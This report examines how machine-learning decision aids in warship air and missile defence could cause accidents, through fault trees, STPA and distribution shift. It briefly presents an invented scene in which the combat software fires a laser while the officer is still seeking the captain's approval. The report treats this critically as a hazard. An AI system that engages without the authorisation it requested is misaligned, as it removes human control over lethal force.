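# Safety hazards of machine-learning decision aids in ship-based air and missile defence

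## What does an AI decision aid do when a ship defends itself against air attack?

A battle management aid is software that helps a warship's crew identify the objects around the ship, rank the dangerous ones and choose weapons to use against them. Navies have used such software for decades, and for most of that time engineers wrote it as explicit rules. Newer aids also contain machine-learned parts, which are trained on examples. A crew under air attack has minutes at most, and sometimes only seconds, to respond. A learned aid could identify and rank many objects faster than people can, but it could also label an airliner as an attacker or an attacker as harmless.

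*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) describes how an aid of this kind might cause an accident. Five systems-engineering students at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, two of whom worked for the US Missile Defense Agency, wrote the paper. They divided an air-defence engagement into four functions: sense, communicate, engage and kill assessment.

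### The crew and the threats

Operators fight an air attack from the combat information centre, a room of consoles where they watch the radar picture and control the ship's weapons. The captain has the authority to fire and can delegate it to an officer on watch there. Cruz and colleagues open with an invented scene in which a junior officer on the night watch sees an alert on his screen for a missile heading for an aircraft carrier, with "95%" beside it and a prompt to choose whether to engage. He doubts the alert and phones the captain. While they are still talking, the software fires the ship's laser because the missile has crossed a preset threshold, destroying it about one nautical mile from the carrier.

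The attackers differ widely in speed and height. A sea-skimming missile flies just above the water, in some cases at twice the speed of sound, and the curve of the earth hides it from the ship's radar until it is close. A ballistic missile arcs high and comes down steeply. The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) lists both among the threats that NATO crews practise against. Drones are often small, slow and cheap, and their erratic flight makes them hard to detect. Hostile crewed aircraft share the sky with friendly ones and with airliners, so the crew has to tell them apart. A friendly aircraft's transponder answers a coded radio query, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF). An aircraft that does not answer is not necessarily hostile, because its transponder may have failed or the pilot may have left it off.

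A ship may have to defend against several kinds of threat at once. The U.S. Navy reports that in Vigilant Wyvern, a test in Hawaii, the destroyer USS Carl M. Levin intercepted two short-range ballistic missile targets while engaging two drones that simulated anti-ship cruise missiles.

A ship defends itself with countermeasures, which are anything the crew uses to defeat a threat. Some destroy the threat (hard kill) and others deceive or jam it (soft kill). A US destroyer carries several of each. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, an entry in the annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office, lists Standard and Evolved Sea Sparrow interceptor missiles, a five-inch gun, the Phalanx close-in gun and an electronic warfare system. Many ships also launch decoys. A person or a machine has to match these countermeasures to the threats.

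### What Aegis already automates

US cruisers and destroyers do that matching through the Aegis Combat System, which was first deployed in 1983. According to *Aegis Combat System*, a page from its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, more than 120 ships carry it, in navies that include those of Japan, Australia, South Korea, Spain and Norway. Its radar searches, tracks and guides missiles at the same time, and can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The command and decision element, a computer program at the centre of the system, connects the radar to the weapons.

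Aegis was highly automatic from the start, long before machine learning had any part in it. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes the older method of recognising targets in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). He writes that designers of US autonomous weapons gave them a library of approved targets. The software compares an object's characteristics with the library, and if nothing matches, the weapon does not attack. An engineer can read such a library and the rules around it. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain*, by Johnson, Green and colleagues, describes two waves of AI. The first consisted of rule-based systems, which could reason but not learn. The second consists of statistical systems such as deep neural networks, which can perceive and learn but have limited ability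 to reason or generalise.

An AI aid would replace or supplement parts of a defence process that already runs largely by computer.

### One engagement, from first detection to the last check

Suppose a destroyer's radar picks up a small object low over the water. It is closing on the ship and gives no IFF reply.

Cruz and colleagues divide the **sense** function into detecting, tracking and identifying, in that order. Hand-coded software handles the first two well. The radar registers an echo, the computer opens a track (the combat system's running record of the object's position, speed, height and identity), and the command and decision software merges reports from other sensors into it. Identification is harder, and hand-coded software does it by checking the track against identification friend or foe (IFF), flight path, speed and similar clues.

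A learned aid could help here with radar processing and with assigning the identity label. Radar struggles to separate a low-flying object from echoes off waves, and Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, a US Navy article, reports that machine learning now speeds up radar processing and filters out this noise. For identification, Rebellion Defense, a US software company, has been developing Iris, a program that sits on top of a ship's existing systems and helps sailors judge, for example, whether a flying object is more likely an airliner or an armed drone. In Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025), the company's chief executive gives the example of an object that transmits an airliner's identity but is smaller than a passenger jet and moving very slowly, and so deserves a second look. An engineer could write that check by hand in an afternoon.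 Machine learning is more useful when the pattern is too faint or complex for anyone to write down, and a person will struggle to check the answer in those same cases.

Most of the deciding happens in the **communicate** function. The ship's network distributes the track, and software estimates what the threat will hit and how to stop it, then produces a course of action. Aegis already does much of this with coded algorithms. Rich Calabrese, who directed surface-navy mission systems at Lockheed Martin, described the trade-offs in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat*. The software evaluates whether to fire a long-range missile early, whether to target the aircraft that would launch the attack, and whether the ship can safely wait.

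A learned aid would rank the contacts and pair each with a weapon, based on past or simulated engagements. Ranking is the main difficulty when there are thirty contacts rather than one. In Cruz and colleagues' model, the engagement then either proceeds under full automation or keeps a person in the loop, who works from the concept of operations, the written plan for how a crew fights with its systems. Keeping a person in the loop is slower. Full automation can handle more threats at once, but they add that it can do so only as far as its programming data allow.

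**Engage.** The combat system selects a launcher, sends the command and launches an interceptor at our low-flying object. According to Watermolen, Aegis operators select the weapon, and the weapon control software calculates the timing, the intercept point and the firing parameters. Hardware also limits how many targets a ship can engage at once. Some interceptors need a separate radar beam on the target during the last part of their flight, and an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer has only three illuminators to provide it. Newer missiles with their own radar seekers ease this limit.

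Machine learning has least to offer in this function, because the equations of geometry and physics work well for calculating where a missile will meet a target that flies predictably. There is a better case for using a learned aid to coordinate the ship's defences, by choosing which mix of missiles, jammers, decoys and lasers to use and in what order. Calabrese spoke of automating this coordination of hard kill and soft kill within Aegis.

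**Kill assessment.** After each shot, the system follows the interceptor to the target and judges whether the threat is gone. It then produces a kill message, which ends the engagement, or a miss message, which restarts the whole sequence. In the simulation that Cruz and colleagues built, a random draw with a preset probability of kill decides the result of each shot, and the ship keeps firing until it destroys the threat. If that probability is *p*, the ship needs 1/*p* shots on average, so about 1.4 interceptors at 70 per cent and two at 50 per cent.

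A real ship has to judge from radar returns whether an interceptor has destroyed the incoming missile. The missile's track may vanish, break into fragments or continue with a wobble. Hand-coded software applies thresholds to these signs, and a learned classifier could weigh them together. Wrongly reporting a miss wastes an interceptor, but wrongly reporting a kill is worse because the ship stops defending itself against a missile that is still approaching.

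Johnson and colleagues divide the sequence more finely, into 28 functions from initial detection to final evaluation, and consider which AI methods might suit each. They note that functions with more decision risk often need a human. That is a sensible rule, but it doesn't specify what the human should do in the time available.

### How a classifier learns, and why it returns a score

The learned component that would identify the contact is a classifier. Developers usually build one by supervised learning. They gather many past contacts, describe each one in numbers (speed, height, strength of the radar echo and so on) and attach the correct label to each. The model is a formula with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. For a given contact the formula produces one raw score *z* for every class on the developers' list, and a common final step turns these into shares that add up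 to one:

*p*(class *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If the raw scores are 4 for "missile", 1 for "aircraft" and 0 for "drone", the shares are 93.6, 4.7 and 1.7 per cent. In training, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's share. It is 0.07 if the contact was a missile and 3.07 if it was an aircraft. A training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this many times over the whole data set.

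The 93.6 per cent therefore comes from the formula and the examples, and a crew that reads it as a measured fact about the object will go wrong in at least two ways. First, the shares must add up to one across the classes that the developers listed. If they did not include balloons, the classifier still divides a weather balloon's hundred per cent among missile, aircraft and drone, and one of those shares can be very high. Unless developers add the option, a classifier cannot return "no match", as the coded library that Work describes does for an object outside it. Second, the procedure does not guarantee that about 94 of every hundred contacts with scores near 94 per cent are missiles. Developers have to test that on fresh data, and the result holds only while the ship keeps meeting contacts like those in the test. Although the machine in the story was right, the fictional officer's hesitation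 was reasonable, because the "95%" on his screen would need this kind of testing behind it before it could justify a shot.

### Recommending, acting unless vetoed, acting alone

The same score can have very different effects, depending on what the ship's systems do with it. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs US practice, provides terms for three arrangements.

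| Arrangement | The crew's part | US term |
|---|---|---|
| The aid recommends | An operator selects the target before a weapon engages it | Semi-autonomous |
| The system acts unless vetoed | Operators supervise and can stop an engagement | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| The system acts alone | Operators activate it and need do nothing more | Autonomous |

The directive classes supervised autonomous systems as a subset of autonomous systems, because both can select and engage a target with no further human input. In a semi-autonomous system, software may find, track, identify and prioritise targets and time the shot, provided that an operator selects the targets. Under this definition, an officer who approves the top entry on a list that software has compiled, ranked and labelled is still in control.

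Cruz and colleagues use a coarser split. Their "semi-automatic" setting, which they concentrate on, ranges from pure advice to carrying out operations under certain conditions, such as when time is short. In their "automatic" setting, the AI acts on its own. Their opening scene shows how easily a ship can shift from one arrangement to another. The system displays a request for permission to fire, nobody answers, and it fires anyway, so the request was in effect only a chance to object.

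Aegis can work in more than one of these ways. Work classes it as a human-supervised autonomous system, with an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle, and writes that it can return quickly to human control. Calabrese said in The War Zone that Aegis could in theory operate fully autonomously, and that the choice depends on how far the crew trusts it. In the middle arrangement, usually called command by negation, the system proceeds unless the operator stops it. Calabrese also said that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop", which raises doubt about whether the operator would have time to stop it.

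This matters for learned aids because their makers tend to present them as advisers. An aid that suggests an identity is only an adviser if an operator reads the suggestion and decides independently. If the identity goes straight into the track while the ship is in an automatic mode that acts on tracks, the aid's output helps determine whether the ship fires a missile.

US policy does not forbid that. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Autonomous weapons normally need a special senior review, but the directive exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they target objects and not people. Ship air defence falls within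 that exemption, though the ordinary rules on testing and safety still apply. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

### What navies have tried and what they use

In May 2021 the Royal Navy destroyer HMS Dragon and frigate HMS Lancaster tried out two AI decision aids, Startle and Sycoiea, during Formidable Shield, a NATO exercise off Scotland and Norway with live missiles as targets. Scott's *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of ‘ASD/FS-21'* reported that Startle, from the company Roke, gave real-time alerts and recommendations to the operators watching the air picture. Sycoiea, from CGI, went on to identify nearby threats and how to deal with them, according to UKAuthority. Together they covered much of the sense and communicate functions. The UK government's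 *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* classed the event as an operational experiment, and in September 2021 Cruz and colleagues still wrote that air and missile defence took place without AI or machine learning. The exercise is limited evidence of how the aids would perform in combat, because a crew in an exercise expects an attack, which makes identification much easier.

Aegis has since begun using machine learning regularly for sensing. Watermolen's article of June 2025 describes this use in the present tense, and Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026) explains the procedure. Ships send their mission data ashore, where specialists at the company process them to produce a new file of weights that helps the radar separate real threats from other tracks. Processing that took weeks by hand now takes hours. Because the certified software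 around the weights stays the same, the company avoids a months-long upgrade each time. It is still developing a kit to process the data on board.

The manufacturer also says the learning algorithms identify the best defensive weapon, which would extend their role well beyond the radar. A company article is not enough evidence for that claim. Neither that article nor the Navy's gives an error rate, and the Aegis entry in the 2025 fiscal year report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, does not mention machine learning. DOT&E had too little data to determine the operational effectiveness of the current Aegis Baseline 9 series or the newer Baseline 10, and it reported continuing concerns about software stability in the display system and the older radar.

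Aids that would advise on identity and weapons are at an earlier stage of development. Eckstein (2023), in *How the US Navy is creating the ‘nirvana of one combat system’*, reported that the US Navy was developing decision aids for its Integrated Combat System, a common software base meant for the whole surface fleet. Lockheed Martin delivered the first version built on that base in May 2026, with updates to follow every six months (Seapower, 2026). Future aids can now reach ships more quickly, but the delivery is little indication of whether any learned aid has been installed this way. Iris, which is meant to help sailors spot, track and predict targets and assign weapons to them, would be the closest American counterpart to the British pair. Defense One reported in April 2025 that the plan was to put Iris prototypes on two warships and test them in 2026.

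The firmest recent commitment is a production contract that the US Navy awarded to the company Applied Intuition in October 2026 to put an AI perception system on five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers (Naval Today, *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech*, 2026). The system uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect, track and classify other vessels, and warns the bridge of any on a dangerous course. It does not defend against air attack, but software updates can add other detection models that use the same computers, sensor connections and data links, without the ship returning to port.

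## How is a failure of the aid traced to the accident it can cause?

Safety engineers try to work out in advance how a weapon could cause an accident, and they describe each route as a chain of steps from the first error to the harm. US military programmes take most of their terms for this from MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), a Department of Defense standard. The department's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems to follow it.

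Cruz and colleagues use a chain of four steps. The table takes two invented accidents through it.

| Step | Meaning | The ship fires on an airliner | A missile hits the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | A specific way in which a person or machine goes wrong | The aid labels a climbing airliner as an attacking aircraft | The aid needs 20 seconds to rank the contacts, and the crew has 15 |
| Hazard | A condition that could lead to a mishap | The combat system holds a hostile identity for a harmless aircraft | A missile is closing and no weapon is assigned to it |
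| Mishap | The harmful event | An interceptor destroys the airliner | The missile strikes the ship |
| Mishap effect | The resulting loss | Passengers and crew die | Sailors die and the ship loses its radar |

A hazard can exist for some time without doing harm. In the airliner example, the false identity might stay in the combat system for ten minutes before somebody corrects it. Several failures could have put it there, such as a wrong label from the aid, a dead transponder or an operator's keyboard error. Fixing only the aid leaves the other causes of the hazard in place, which is a good reason to list hazards separately from failures.

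Cruz and colleagues cite the standard for the whole chain, but the wording is partly their own. The Department of Defense defines "hazard" and "mishap", and uses "causal factor" for whatever triggers a hazard. It does not define "failure mode" or "mishap effect". *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a conference talk by a US Navy engineer, presents almost the same chain and places the causal factors in the human, the subsystem or the interface.

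With a learned aid, the causal factor may arise long before the engagement. Green lists mislabelled examples and data sets that omit unusual scenarios among the causes that arise before deployment. An investigator may therefore trace a wrong label on a console to training data prepared ashore years earlier.

The standard, 882E, offers little help with this. Green noted in October 2023 that it contained no guidance on AI or machine learning, and quoted the cover letter of a draft successor from January 2021, which called the existing guidance on these topics "woefully lacking". 882E is still in use, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) cites it in a safety supplement issued on 1 May.

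### From functions to safety concerns

The Cruz study was one of four student projects in a larger Naval Postgraduate School programme sponsored by the US Navy's warfare systems directorate. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) summarises the programme and gives three reasons to expect serious safety problems from AI in tactical decisions. AI systems adapt and can behave in ways that nobody intended, they depend on data that must be representative and uncorrupted, and their operators must trust them to the right degree.

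Cruz and colleagues began with a model of an ordinary engagement. They used Innoslate, a systems-engineering program, to break its four functions into numbered steps, then asked what could go wrong at each. This produced thirty safety concerns, nine for sensing and seven for each of the other functions. Concern S-9, for instance, is misidentifying a friendly object as a threat. C-6 is choosing an outdated course of action, and K-4 is a miss that the system counts as a kill.

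They gave each concern one or more of four labels for its possible cause.

| Failure type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | A system, or the link between two systems, stops working properly | A launcher malfunctions |
| AI programming | The aid contains an incorrect or unintended error | The aid labels a hostile contact as harmless |
| Adversarial attack | An enemy attacks or manipulates the system | An intruder hacks the command network |
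| Human-machine interaction | The crew and the system misunderstand each other | An operator misreads the display or distrusts the aid |

The labels are a useful prompt for an analyst, but they are broad. "AI programming", for example, covers both a coding error and a model that learned accurately from unrepresentative examples. A programmer can correct the coding error, but the second problem requires different data and may never be found by inspecting the code.

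Concern E-7, a person not following a recommended command, is oddly labelled only as an adversarial attack, with a note about a possible insider threat. A sailor who refuses to fire because the aid has mistaken an airliner for a bomber would fall under the same entry as a saboteur. The study lists mistrust of the aid as a separate concern, with different labels. Because the list counts not following the aid as a failure, it should also count following a wrong recommendation, but none of the thirty concerns covers that.

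### Three scenarios, one of them about a ship defending itself

Listing concerns function by function means starting from a failure and working out what might follow. In the next stage, Cruz and colleagues chose a mishap in each of three scenarios and worked backwards, drawing a tree of the hazards and failure modes that could lead to it.

| Scenario | Mishap | Hazards | Distinct failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|
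| Ballistic missile defence | A missile reaches the United States | Slow response; ineffective countermeasure; wrong lethal object; wrong place or time of the countermeasure's impact | 13 |
| Ship self-defence | Drones hit a destroyer, or the destroyer fires on harmless drones | Misidentification; ineffective response | 9 |
| Area defence | An attack on an airfield succeeds | Nobody engages the threat; the defenders engage it but do not neutralise it | 7 |

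In the **ballistic missile** scenario, an intercontinental missile with a suspected nuclear warhead is heading for the United States. Commanders devise a response from their standard procedures while an AI system on the same command network devises its own, and the two may conflict. The study's interest here is whether the people trust the machine. Its tree divides the causes of each hazard between them:

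| Hazard | Failures by the crew | Failures by the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Slow response | Late decision; slow procedures for working with the aid | Late recommendation; recommendation not updated |
| Ineffective countermeasure | Conflict between the crew's plan and the aid's | Wrong countermeasure calculation; wrong handling of a misfire |
| Wrong lethal object | Outdated concept of operations; limited training | Wrong impact calculation; undetected fault in a subsystem |
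| Wrong place or time of impact | Decision delayed by conflicting advice; wrong concept of operations or training | Wrong impact calculation; recommendation not updated |

The lethal object is the one object in a group, usually the warhead, that the defenders must destroy. The branch for choosing the wrong object is the weakest part of the tree because none of the four entries describes the obvious failure for a learned aid, which is mistaking a decoy or a piece of debris for the warhead.

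The ship scenario concerns training data. An Aegis destroyer is patrolling contested waters, and its aid has processed data on several drone swarms, all apparently there to watch the ship. A much smaller swarm approaches, the aid does not recognise it as a threat, and the drones attack. Cruz and colleagues trace the misidentification to causes such as outdated data on enemy tactics, meaningless patterns the model has learned, and new data that displaces the old. They drew a second tree for the opposite mistake, in which the ship fires on a harmless swarm.

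That second tree comes closest in the study to covering the shooting down of an airliner, but it is a poor substitute. Cruz and colleagues write that firing on the harmless swarm "may not pose an inherent safety concern", and worry mainly that the enemy will retaliate. That view is reasonable for unmanned surveillance drones, but not for an aircraft with people in it. Both ship trees also divide their causes into faults in the training data and faults in the AI, with no separate branch for the crew.

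In the **area defence** scenario, bombers and the cruise missiles they have launched threaten an airfield. A strategic-level aid recommends stopping the bombers, but the local aid deals with the cruise missiles instead. Most of the failure modes concern communication between the two levels, such as the lack of a procedure for handling a disagreement.

Two of the hazards in the table, the wrong lethal object and the wrong place or time of impact, come only from the ballistic missile scenario, in which land-based interceptors protect the United States. They can still matter at sea, because Aegis destroyers also engage ballistic missiles, but the study did not analyse either hazard for a ship's weapons and crew.

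The trees contain 29 different failure modes in total. Nineteen are labelled operational, fifteen AI programming, eight human-machine interaction and two adversarial attack, and some have more than one label. These counts depend on how the students divided up their scenarios, so they do not show how often each kind of failure would occur. For example, splitting "limited training" into three entries would have raised the human-machine interaction share without any change aboard a ship.

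Some of the thirty original concerns also dropped out between the two stages. The 29 failure modes do not include a miss recorded as a kill or the launch of the wrong interceptor. An analyst extending the study could start by checking each concern against the trees and adding a branch for any that is missing.

### A fault tree with numbers

Cruz and colleagues rated each failure mode by judgement and put no probabilities on their trees, because the aids were hypothetical. A full fault tree can go further. It has a mishap at the top and two kinds of junction below. At an AND gate, all the events underneath must happen for the one above to happen, while at an OR gate any one is enough.

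Suppose a destroyer meets an airliner that has strayed from its usual route. The ship will shoot it down because of the aid's mistake only if three things all happen, so an AND gate joins them. The figures are invented.

- The aid labels the airliner hostile: 0.01.
- The crew confirms the label, given that the aid has made this mistake: 0.3.
- Nobody aborts the engagement in time, given that the crew has confirmed: 0.8.

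*P*(ship shoots down the airliner) = 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0024

That is 24 accidents in every 10,000 such encounters. The tree also shows how much each safeguard reduces the risk. Cutting the crew's rate of wrong confirmation from 0.3 to 0.15 halves the accident rate, and so does cutting the aid's error rate from 0.01 to 0.005. A navy can then consider which is easier to achieve.

The crew could also make the mistake when the aid is right. Suppose the crew overrules a correct "non-hostile" label in 5 of every 10,000 encounters, and the chance of an abort stays the same. This route has a probability of 0.99 × 0.0005 × 0.8, or about 0.0004. An OR gate combines it with the first route. Because the aid cannot be both right and wrong about the same airliner, the two probabilities can be added, giving a total of about 0.0028.

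The aid's error rate is hard to establish. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) explains that engineers can check conventional software by reviewing its code and running automated tests of its branches, but that these methods do not work on a trained model. Testing every possible input would take too long even for small systems. The 0.01 figure would therefore have to come from a sample of test encounters.

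### When the crew and the aid share a mistake

The multiplication above is valid only because the second and third figures are conditional. The 0.3 is the chance that the crew confirms a mistake the aid has already made. An analyst who overlooked this might use the error rate of a crew working without the aid. If that were also 0.01, the calculation would give 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.00008, which is thirty times too low.

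A person who checks a machine's answer often relies on the same evidence the machine used. For example, an aid might compare each contact with a week-old file of scheduled civil flights. If an airliner is on a service that started since then, the aid finds no match and labels it hostile. An officer who doubts the label then checks the flight list on another console, which draws on the same file. The officer finds no match either, and so has spent time becoming more confident in the label without gaining any new information.

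If this raises the chance of confirmation from 0.3 to 0.9, the probability of the accident becomes:

0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0072

The risk has tripled, although the aid is no less accurate. In reality, the stale file would probably make the aid less accurate too. If its error rate also rose to 0.03, the risk would be 0.0216, nine times the original figure.

Engineers call these dependent failures, or common-cause failures when one fault produces several others. A fault tree can represent them if the analyst includes the shared cause as its own event, here "the flight file is out of date", and works out the branches separately for when it is true and when it is false. Finding the shared causes is harder than the arithmetic. For every pair of events under an AND gate, the analyst has to look for anything both depend on, such as a sensor, a database, a network or a warning that morning to expect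 an attack.

Cruz and colleagues list ten hazards common to computer systems, including power loss, corrupt data and insider threats, several of which could affect many branches of a tree at once. But they assess these hazards separately from the scenarios and then rate the failure modes one by one, so their analysis does not show the combined effect of a shared fault.

One of the study's remedies could make the problem worse. To prevent conflicts between the commanders and the AI in the ballistic missile scenario, the study recommends keeping the concept of operations up to date and programming the aid to follow it, so that "decisions of both the humans and AI correlate". The case for this is strong when a nuclear warhead is minutes away, because the defenders have no time for disagreement. But in the rare engagement where the plan does not fit, the crew and the aid will be wrong together,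 and neither will serve as a check on the other. Whether the time saved is worth losing that check depends on how often the plan is wrong and how often a second opinion would arrive in time to be useful, and the study estimates neither.

### Is a successful enemy attack a safety failure?

In 882E, a mishap involves *unintentional* death, injury or damage. Shooting down an airliner qualifies, because the crew meant to hit an attacker. A missile strike on the ship fits less well, because the enemy intended it. The Department of Defense describes system safety as the pursuit of acceptable risk "within the constraints of operational effectiveness", which treats the ability to win a fight as a limit on safety work rather than its subject. Cruz and colleagues nevertheless count a successful attack as a mishap in all three scenarios.

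Counting missed threats as accidents, along with wrongful shots, has a practical justification. If only wrongful shots counted, the safest aid would be one that never recommended firing, even though it would endanger the ship's own sailors. An aid that fails to notice a missile is as dangerous to them as one that fires on friendly forces.

Reducing the danger of missing an attacker often increases the danger of shooting down an airliner. If designers make the aid label contacts hostile more readily, it will miss fewer attackers but mislabel more airliners. In the invented tree, doubling the aid's error on airliners to 0.02 doubles the chance of shooting one down to 0.0048, while the chance of a missile getting through falls by some other amount. Adding the two chances into a single risk score would hide this trade-off and the judgement it involves about how many civilian lives a navy will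 put at risk to protect its own crew. The two ship trees in the study avoid this problem because each has its own mishap at the top.

Unlike a worn valve, an attacker can seek out the failures that will do the most harm. An attacker who learns that the aid ignores small swarms, for example, will send small swarms. A failure probability estimated from peacetime tests can therefore be fairly accurate for airliners but far too low for attackers.

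After the study appeared, the Pentagon added a definition of civilian harm to the standard in a change of 27 September 2023 (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The definition covers the death or injury of civilians, and damage to civilian objects, as a result of military operations during hostilities, whether or not the harm was intended. It might not cover an airliner shot down by a ship on a tense peacetime patrol, but the older definition of a mishap still would.

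The change came out of a wider plan to reduce civilian harm, which called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as a pre-planned abort after launch. If such a feature let the crew call off half of the mistaken shots that would otherwise go ahead, the 0.8 in the fault tree would become 0.4 and the probability of the accident would fall from 0.0024 to 0.0012, even with no improvement in the aid.

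### Harm with no part broken

A fault tree leads the analyst to look for things that fail, but some accidents happen even though every part does what its designers specified. The area defence scenario comes close to this. Each aid gives a defensible recommendation for its own level of command, and the danger arises because there is no rule for choosing between the two. Cruz and colleagues list the missing rule as a failure mode, "insufficient protocol for non-concurrence", which stretches the term but does include the problem in their scheme.

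Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with such accidents in mind. Green presents some of Leveson's lessons, adapted for AI, including that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe and that reliable software is not necessarily safe. STPA treats an accident as a loss of control. An analyst first states the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. Next, the analyst asks when each control action would be unsafe. Finally, the analyst works out why the controller might issue it then, or why the rest of the system might not carry out a safe instruction properly.

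Consider a single recommendation from the aid, "engage this contact", for the object from the earlier example that is flying low towards the destroyer and gives no IFF reply. If an operator decides, the recommendation is strictly information for the person in control. In an automatic mode it works as a command. STPA examines four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| The aid's action | Unsafe if | Possible loss |
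|---|---|---|
| It does not recommend engaging | The contact is a missile heading for the ship | The missile hits |
| It recommends engaging | The contact is a light aircraft with a dead transponder | The ship shoots down civilians |
| It recommends engaging too early or too late | An IFF reply is still on its way, or an interceptor can no longer reach the missile in time | The ship hits a friend, or the missile hits the ship |
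| It withdraws the recommendation too soon or keeps it up too long | A damaged missile is still flying, or the contact has turned away | The missile hits, or the ship fires on a contact that poses no threat |

One failure is a recommendation that stays on the screen too long. The aid recommends engaging while the contact is 40 seconds away, and the officer phones the captain and reads out the details. Ten seconds later the contact turns away. The radar tracks the turn correctly, but the designers specified that the aid should reconsider a recommendation only when the contact's identity changes, and the contact is still listed as "unknown, assumed hostile". The captain approves the shot based on the details the officer read out, and the officer still sees the recommendation on the screen and fires.

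The fault in this story lies in the specification and in the time the phone call takes. Nothing has broken, the software meets its specification, and the officer has followed the procedure by asking for permission. An STPA analyst would turn this fault into a design requirement, for example that the aid must withdraw a recommendation to engage when the contact stops closing on the ship, and must alert whoever is about to act on the recommendation.

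Cruz and colleagues' method differs less from STPA than this example may suggest, because their ballistic missile fault tree already includes "failure to update time sensitive recommendation". They found it by thinking carefully about a scenario. STPA makes such cases harder to overlook because the analyst has to consider every action at the wrong time as well as every wrong action. It does not estimate how likely each case is, so a navy with a limited budget would still need estimates of the kind a fault tree organises. An analyst can use the two methods together, with STPA supplying branches that the fault tree might otherwise lack.

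A 2006 conference paper by Steven Pereira, Grady Lee and Jeffrey Howard described the use of STPA on the US Ballistic Missile Defense System to find ways the system might launch an interceptor inadvertently. Leveson has since reported that the analysis found so many ways that it delayed deployment and testing for six months, and that in many of them all the components were working as intended. The analysis concerned conventional software, so it is not direct evidence of how well STPA works on a learned aid. But it examined a danger that Cruz and colleagues' ballistic missile tree omits. Every branch of that tree begins with a real incoming enemy missile, so the tree doesn't cover an interceptor launched when there is none.

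## Why would the aid mistake a friend for an enemy, or an enemy for something harmless?

In a hypothetical ship self-defence scenario by Cruz and colleagues, developers have trained a destroyer's decision aid on a range of tactical threats so that the same software can serve any US regional command, and the aid keeps learning at sea. Every drone swarm it has encountered has been harmless, so it recommends no engagement when a smaller, hostile swarm arrives.

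The earlier data were accurate but contained no hostile swarm, so training on them would push the "hostile" score for anything resembling a swarm towards zero. The record does not justify a score that low. Even if thirty swarms have come and all were harmless, the true share of hostile ones could still be 9.5 per cent, because a run of thirty harmless swarms would then happen about one time in twenty (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes that the next swarm comes from the same mix as the last thirty, which is no longer true once an enemy has decided to attack.

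Cruz and colleagues list six failure modes that could lead to misidentification. They mostly don't explain how each would work, so the examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Failure mode | How it could hide the hostile swarm |
|---|---|
| Faulty base algorithms | The software compares swarms by speed and ignores their course |
| Outdated data on enemy tactics | The examples predate the enemy's first use of small armed swarms |
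| Training data leaked to the enemy | The enemy finds out which approaches the aid treats as harmless |
| Meaningless patterns | The aid relies on a coincidence, such as the hour at which harmless swarms came |
| Overwritten or lost training data | An update erases the few examples of armed drones |
| Wrong weighting of new against old data | Weeks of harmless swarms outweigh the armed drones in the original data |

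The study puts the first three under training and the last three under the AI itself. That division is hard to maintain because a model picks up a meaningless pattern from its training data. The last two also depend on how the aid is updated, and are most dangerous if it learns continuously on board, as the study assumes. If specialists ashore produce each new set of weights, as they do for the Aegis radar, they can test the weights against the old examples before the aid uses them.

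Experiments from 2025 and 2026 put numbers on several of these mechanisms, though mostly with drones, buoys and vehicles and not with missiles.

### Changed conditions

A model may misidentify an object that it normally recognises because the surroundings have changed. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The sea can cause this shift because waves return radar echoes whose pattern changes with the weather.

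In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), Zang, Lin and colleagues measured the effect with 71 recordings from a radar at Yantai in China. Each recording lasted about a minute, and they were spread over almost three days in November 2022, with seas from slight to rough. The real targets were two steel buoys and passing cargo ships, and the researchers added a simulated one. They trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and ran each detector on the other 70.

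The detectors made far more mistakes on many of the new recordings but stayed confident. A crew at sea doesn't know the right answers, so an obvious way to monitor a detector is to use its average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. Averaged with equal weight on easy and hard conditions, this estimate was off by 32 percentage points when the detector only had to separate targets from empty sea, and by 38 when there were five classes. The estimates were worst where the detectors did badly, and there they were too optimistic. Developers of a real aid would train it on much more than one minute of sea, so the effect would probably be smaller, but a crew would find it just as hard to notice.

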